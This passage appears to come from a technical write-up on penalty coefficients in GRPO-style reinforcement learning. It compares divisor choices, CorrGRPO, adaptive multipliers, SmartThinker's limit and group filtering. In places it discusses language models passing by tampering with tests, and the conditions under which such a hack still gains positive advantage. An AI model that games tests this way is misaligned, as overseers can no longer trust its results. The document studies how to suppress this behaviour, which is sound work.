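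In the coding experiment, the reward had seven components, including passing all tests, running without errors and running fast. CorrGRPO's average pass rate over four benchmarks was higher than GRPO's at every model size, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. At 7B it reached 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. But at that size, fewer of CorrGRPO's programs ran without errors than GRPO's (80.7% against 85.5%).

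These comparisons do not include a run without division by σ. As attacks become rare, most security groups contain none, and in those groups CorrGRPO gives exactly the same advantages as Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ. Some or all of the gain there may therefore come from dropping σ and not from the correlations.

### Subtracting the penalty after the division

The developer can also standardise only the task reward and subtract the penalty afterwards:

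A = (T − mean(T)) / (σ_T + ε) − κ(b − p)

The effective penalty is κ in every group with both flagged and unflagged responses, however rare the flags are and however little the task reward varies. This makes mistaken flags less harmful than under separate standardisation. In a group of 16 with eight correct answers, a false flag at κ = 1 lowers a response's advantage half as much as a wrong answer does, compared with about twice as much under separate standardisation at λ′ = 1.

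The update disfavours the behaviour only if κ exceeds δ/σ_T. For a lone hack among 15 wrong answers, that threshold is 4.13, so κ = 1 leaves the hack with an advantage of +2.94. This method is therefore better suited to behaviours that earn little task reward, such as a verbal habit, than to test tampering.

Rownak and colleagues used a term of this kind to train a controller for a hybrid vehicle. Each run lasted 3,605 steps and met its target if the battery ended between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. After the division, the algorithm added a fixed bonus to the advantage of every run that met the target. The policy collapsed with a bonus of 1.0, but with a bonus of 0.5, about 80% of runs late in training met the target for the random seed used in the tests.

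They explain that a bonus of 1.0 is as large as the standard deviation of the advantages, so it dominated the ranking of the runs. But they did not subtract the bonus's group mean. If three-quarters of the runs succeed, a bonus of 1.0 raises the average advantage by 0.75, so the update reinforces most of what the policy did, good or bad. This may have contributed to the collapse. The experiment suggests starting well below 1 and subtracting κ(b − p) instead of κb. It does not show that 0.5 is safe for a language model, because the reward also contained other penalties for missing the target.

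The same study varied the coefficient of a penalty that was applied before the division and grew with the size of the miss. With coefficients of 100, 350 and 1,000, the success rates were 39.8%, 79.7% and 49.2%. Rownak and colleagues attribute the decline at 1,000 to noisier gradients. However, their method keeps the variance of the advantages at 1, so the decline more likely occurred because the penalty left too little of that variance for the driving cost.

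### Solving for λ

If the trainer accepts only a total reward, the developer can instead choose λ to produce a desired effective penalty κ. When flags and task reward are uncorrelated,

λ = κσ_T / √(1 − κ²p(1 − p))

For κ = 0.5 and one flag in a group of eight, λ is 0.25 if four answers are correct and 0.17 if seven are. Correlation between the flag and correctness changes these values only slightly. In the group with four correct answers, the exact λ is 0.24 if the flagged answer is correct and 0.27 if it is wrong.

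No λ works when σ_T is zero. The formula gives λ = 0, which removes the penalty, while any positive λ gives an effective penalty of 1/√(p(1 − p)). These groups therefore need a separate rule, such as omitting the penalty. In groups where flags and task reward are uncorrelated, 1/√(p(1 − p)) is also the upper limit on the effective penalty, because a larger κ makes the expression under the root negative.

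### A limit that protects correct answers

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, recalculate the coefficient of a length penalty for each group. They penalise only correct answers and use the largest coefficient that leaves none of them with a negative advantage. If m correct answers are flagged and k of the G answers are correct, the corresponding limit for a fixed penalty is

λ = (G − k)/(G − m)

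With one flagged answer, this is the threshold discussed earlier for correct answers with negative advantages. It falls to 0 when every answer is correct, so the penalty disappears in the groups where a fixed λ would have the greatest effect.

*SmartThinker* compared this rule with a fixed coefficient on a 1.5B model. The fixed coefficient cut the average answer from 9,980 to 3,644 tokens and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 57.5%. The adaptive rule cut the average to 5,169 tokens and raised accuracy to 61.9%. Because the adaptive rule shortened answers less, the comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate at equal length.

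The limit is unsuitable for behaviour that is worse than a wrong answer. A response that passes by tampering with the tests counts as correct, so its advantage cannot fall below zero. The rule also does not discourage a habit that appears only on problems the model always solves.

### The corrections in three groups

The table shows each correction applied to a batch of three groups of eight, with one correct answer flagged in each group. λ is 0.2 where the method uses a fixed λ, and κ is 0.5. The last column is the best basis for comparison because Adam absorbs much of the overall scale. It gives the effective penalty in the all-correct group divided by the value of a correct answer in the group with four correct answers.

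| Method | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct | 8 of 8 correct | Relative strength in the all-correct group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group σ (GRPO) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 3.02 | 1.45 |
| No division | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Batch σ | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Group σ with a floor of 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Penalty after division | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
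| *SmartThinker*'s limit | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

### Coefficients that adjust during training

Instead of choosing λ, the developer can set a limit on the flag rate and let the algorithm adjust λ to meet it, as in the gridworld experiment. A coefficient adjusted this way is a Lagrange multiplier. The method relies on a larger λ producing a stronger penalty, and dividing by a shared σ can prevent this.

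Theorem 4.1 of Girgis and colleagues calculates how a group's update g responds when the algorithm adjusts a multiplier. Their weights on the reward and the penalties are always positive and add up to 1. The algorithm computes them from unrestricted numbers z, and the theorem gives

∂g/∂zₖ = λₖ(∂g/∂λₖ − Σⱼ λⱼ ∂g/∂λⱼ)

The sum covers the weights on the main reward and the penalties. With a shared divisor it is zero, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves standardised advantages unchanged, so it causes no interference between them. The response therefore depends only on ∂g/∂λₖ, which is zero if only that penalty varies in the group.

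Adjusting the multiplier has no effect in a group with uniform task reward, but it works in groups where both the task reward and the penalty vary. The effect of an adjustment therefore differs between groups, and its average changes as the model solves more prompts. Since the weights in this scheme never reach zero, the algorithm can't switch off a penalty that has become too strong in uniform groups. Girgis and colleagues avoid the problem by standardising each part of the reward separately. Skipping the division also avoids it. Using one divisor for the whole batch does too, as long as the task reward varies in some groups.

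They also tested PPO with learned multipliers. Its accuracy on school arithmetic was 89.1% with a 7B model, compared with 88.7% for their own method, but only 60.4% with a 1.5B model, compared with 71.2%. It also requires training a value function.

A learned multiplier can get stuck at its maximum if the model cannot meet the limit. Rownak and colleagues wanted 99% of runs to reach the battery target, but on average only 75.4% did so late in training. One of their two adaptive coefficients reached its maximum by about update 200 and stayed there, and the other remained near its maximum for most seeds, so both then behaved like fixed penalties. The same would happen with a flag limit of 0.5% and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses.

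### Filtering groups

Many trainers discard groups in which every response has the same reward and sample new prompts to fill the batch. If the filter uses the total reward, it keeps groups whose responses differ only in the penalty. If it uses the task reward, it discards them.

*DLER* filters on the total reward, which already includes the length limit. This filter does not change the balance among the remaining groups, but penalty-only groups can make up a growing share of them. If 1% of responses are flagged at random, about 8% of groups of eight contain a flag. Penalty-only groups then make up about 6% of the groups the filter keeps when 44% of all groups have uniform task rewards, and 24% when 80% do.

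Filtering on the task reward removes the cases in which λ cancels, without changing the divisor. However, the model then gets no training against the penalised behaviour on prompts it always or never solves. As it masters more prompts, the penalty applies to fewer of them, and the behaviour may return on the mastered ones. A developer who filters on task reward should therefore measure the flag rate on the discarded groups too.

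### Choosing a change

Before starting a new run, the developer can apply a correction to saved responses, recompute the advantages and compare the pushes. This takes little compute and can rule out corrections that leave the update favouring the behaviour. The table relies on the logged task and penalty parts adding up to the trainer's advantages.

| What the logs show | Change to try first | What to check afterwards |
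|---|---|---|
| Few groups contain both flagged and unflagged responses | Change the prompts or sampling, since no divisor or λ will help | The share of groups with both kinds of response |
| People find the behaviour in unflagged responses | Improve the detector | Missed cases and false flags in a hand-checked sample |
| The push is positive even when recomputed without division | Raise λ above the task gain, allowing for missed detections | The push in each class of group, and the accuracy of wrongly flagged responses |
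| The total push is positive with group σ but negative without division | Use a batch divisor or no division | The flag rate on prompts where the behaviour earns the most reward, and the strength of the KL term |
| The effective penalty is far larger in uniform groups, and lowering λ has little effect | Use a batch divisor, or a floor if the developer wants to keep group σ | Whether the flag rate now responds to λ, and whether the task is still learned as fast |
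| The behaviour earns little task reward, but the penalty's strength varies widely between groups | Subtract κ(b − p) after the division, starting well below κ = 1 | The push on any prompts where the behaviour does earn reward |
| Correct answers get negative advantages and accuracy falls, though the behaviour is only a minor fault | Use *SmartThinker*'s limit, or filter on task reward | The flag rate on prompts that the model always solves |
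| A learned multiplier stays at its maximum | Compare the limit with the detector's false-flag rate, then change the divisor | Whether the multiplier moves both up and down |
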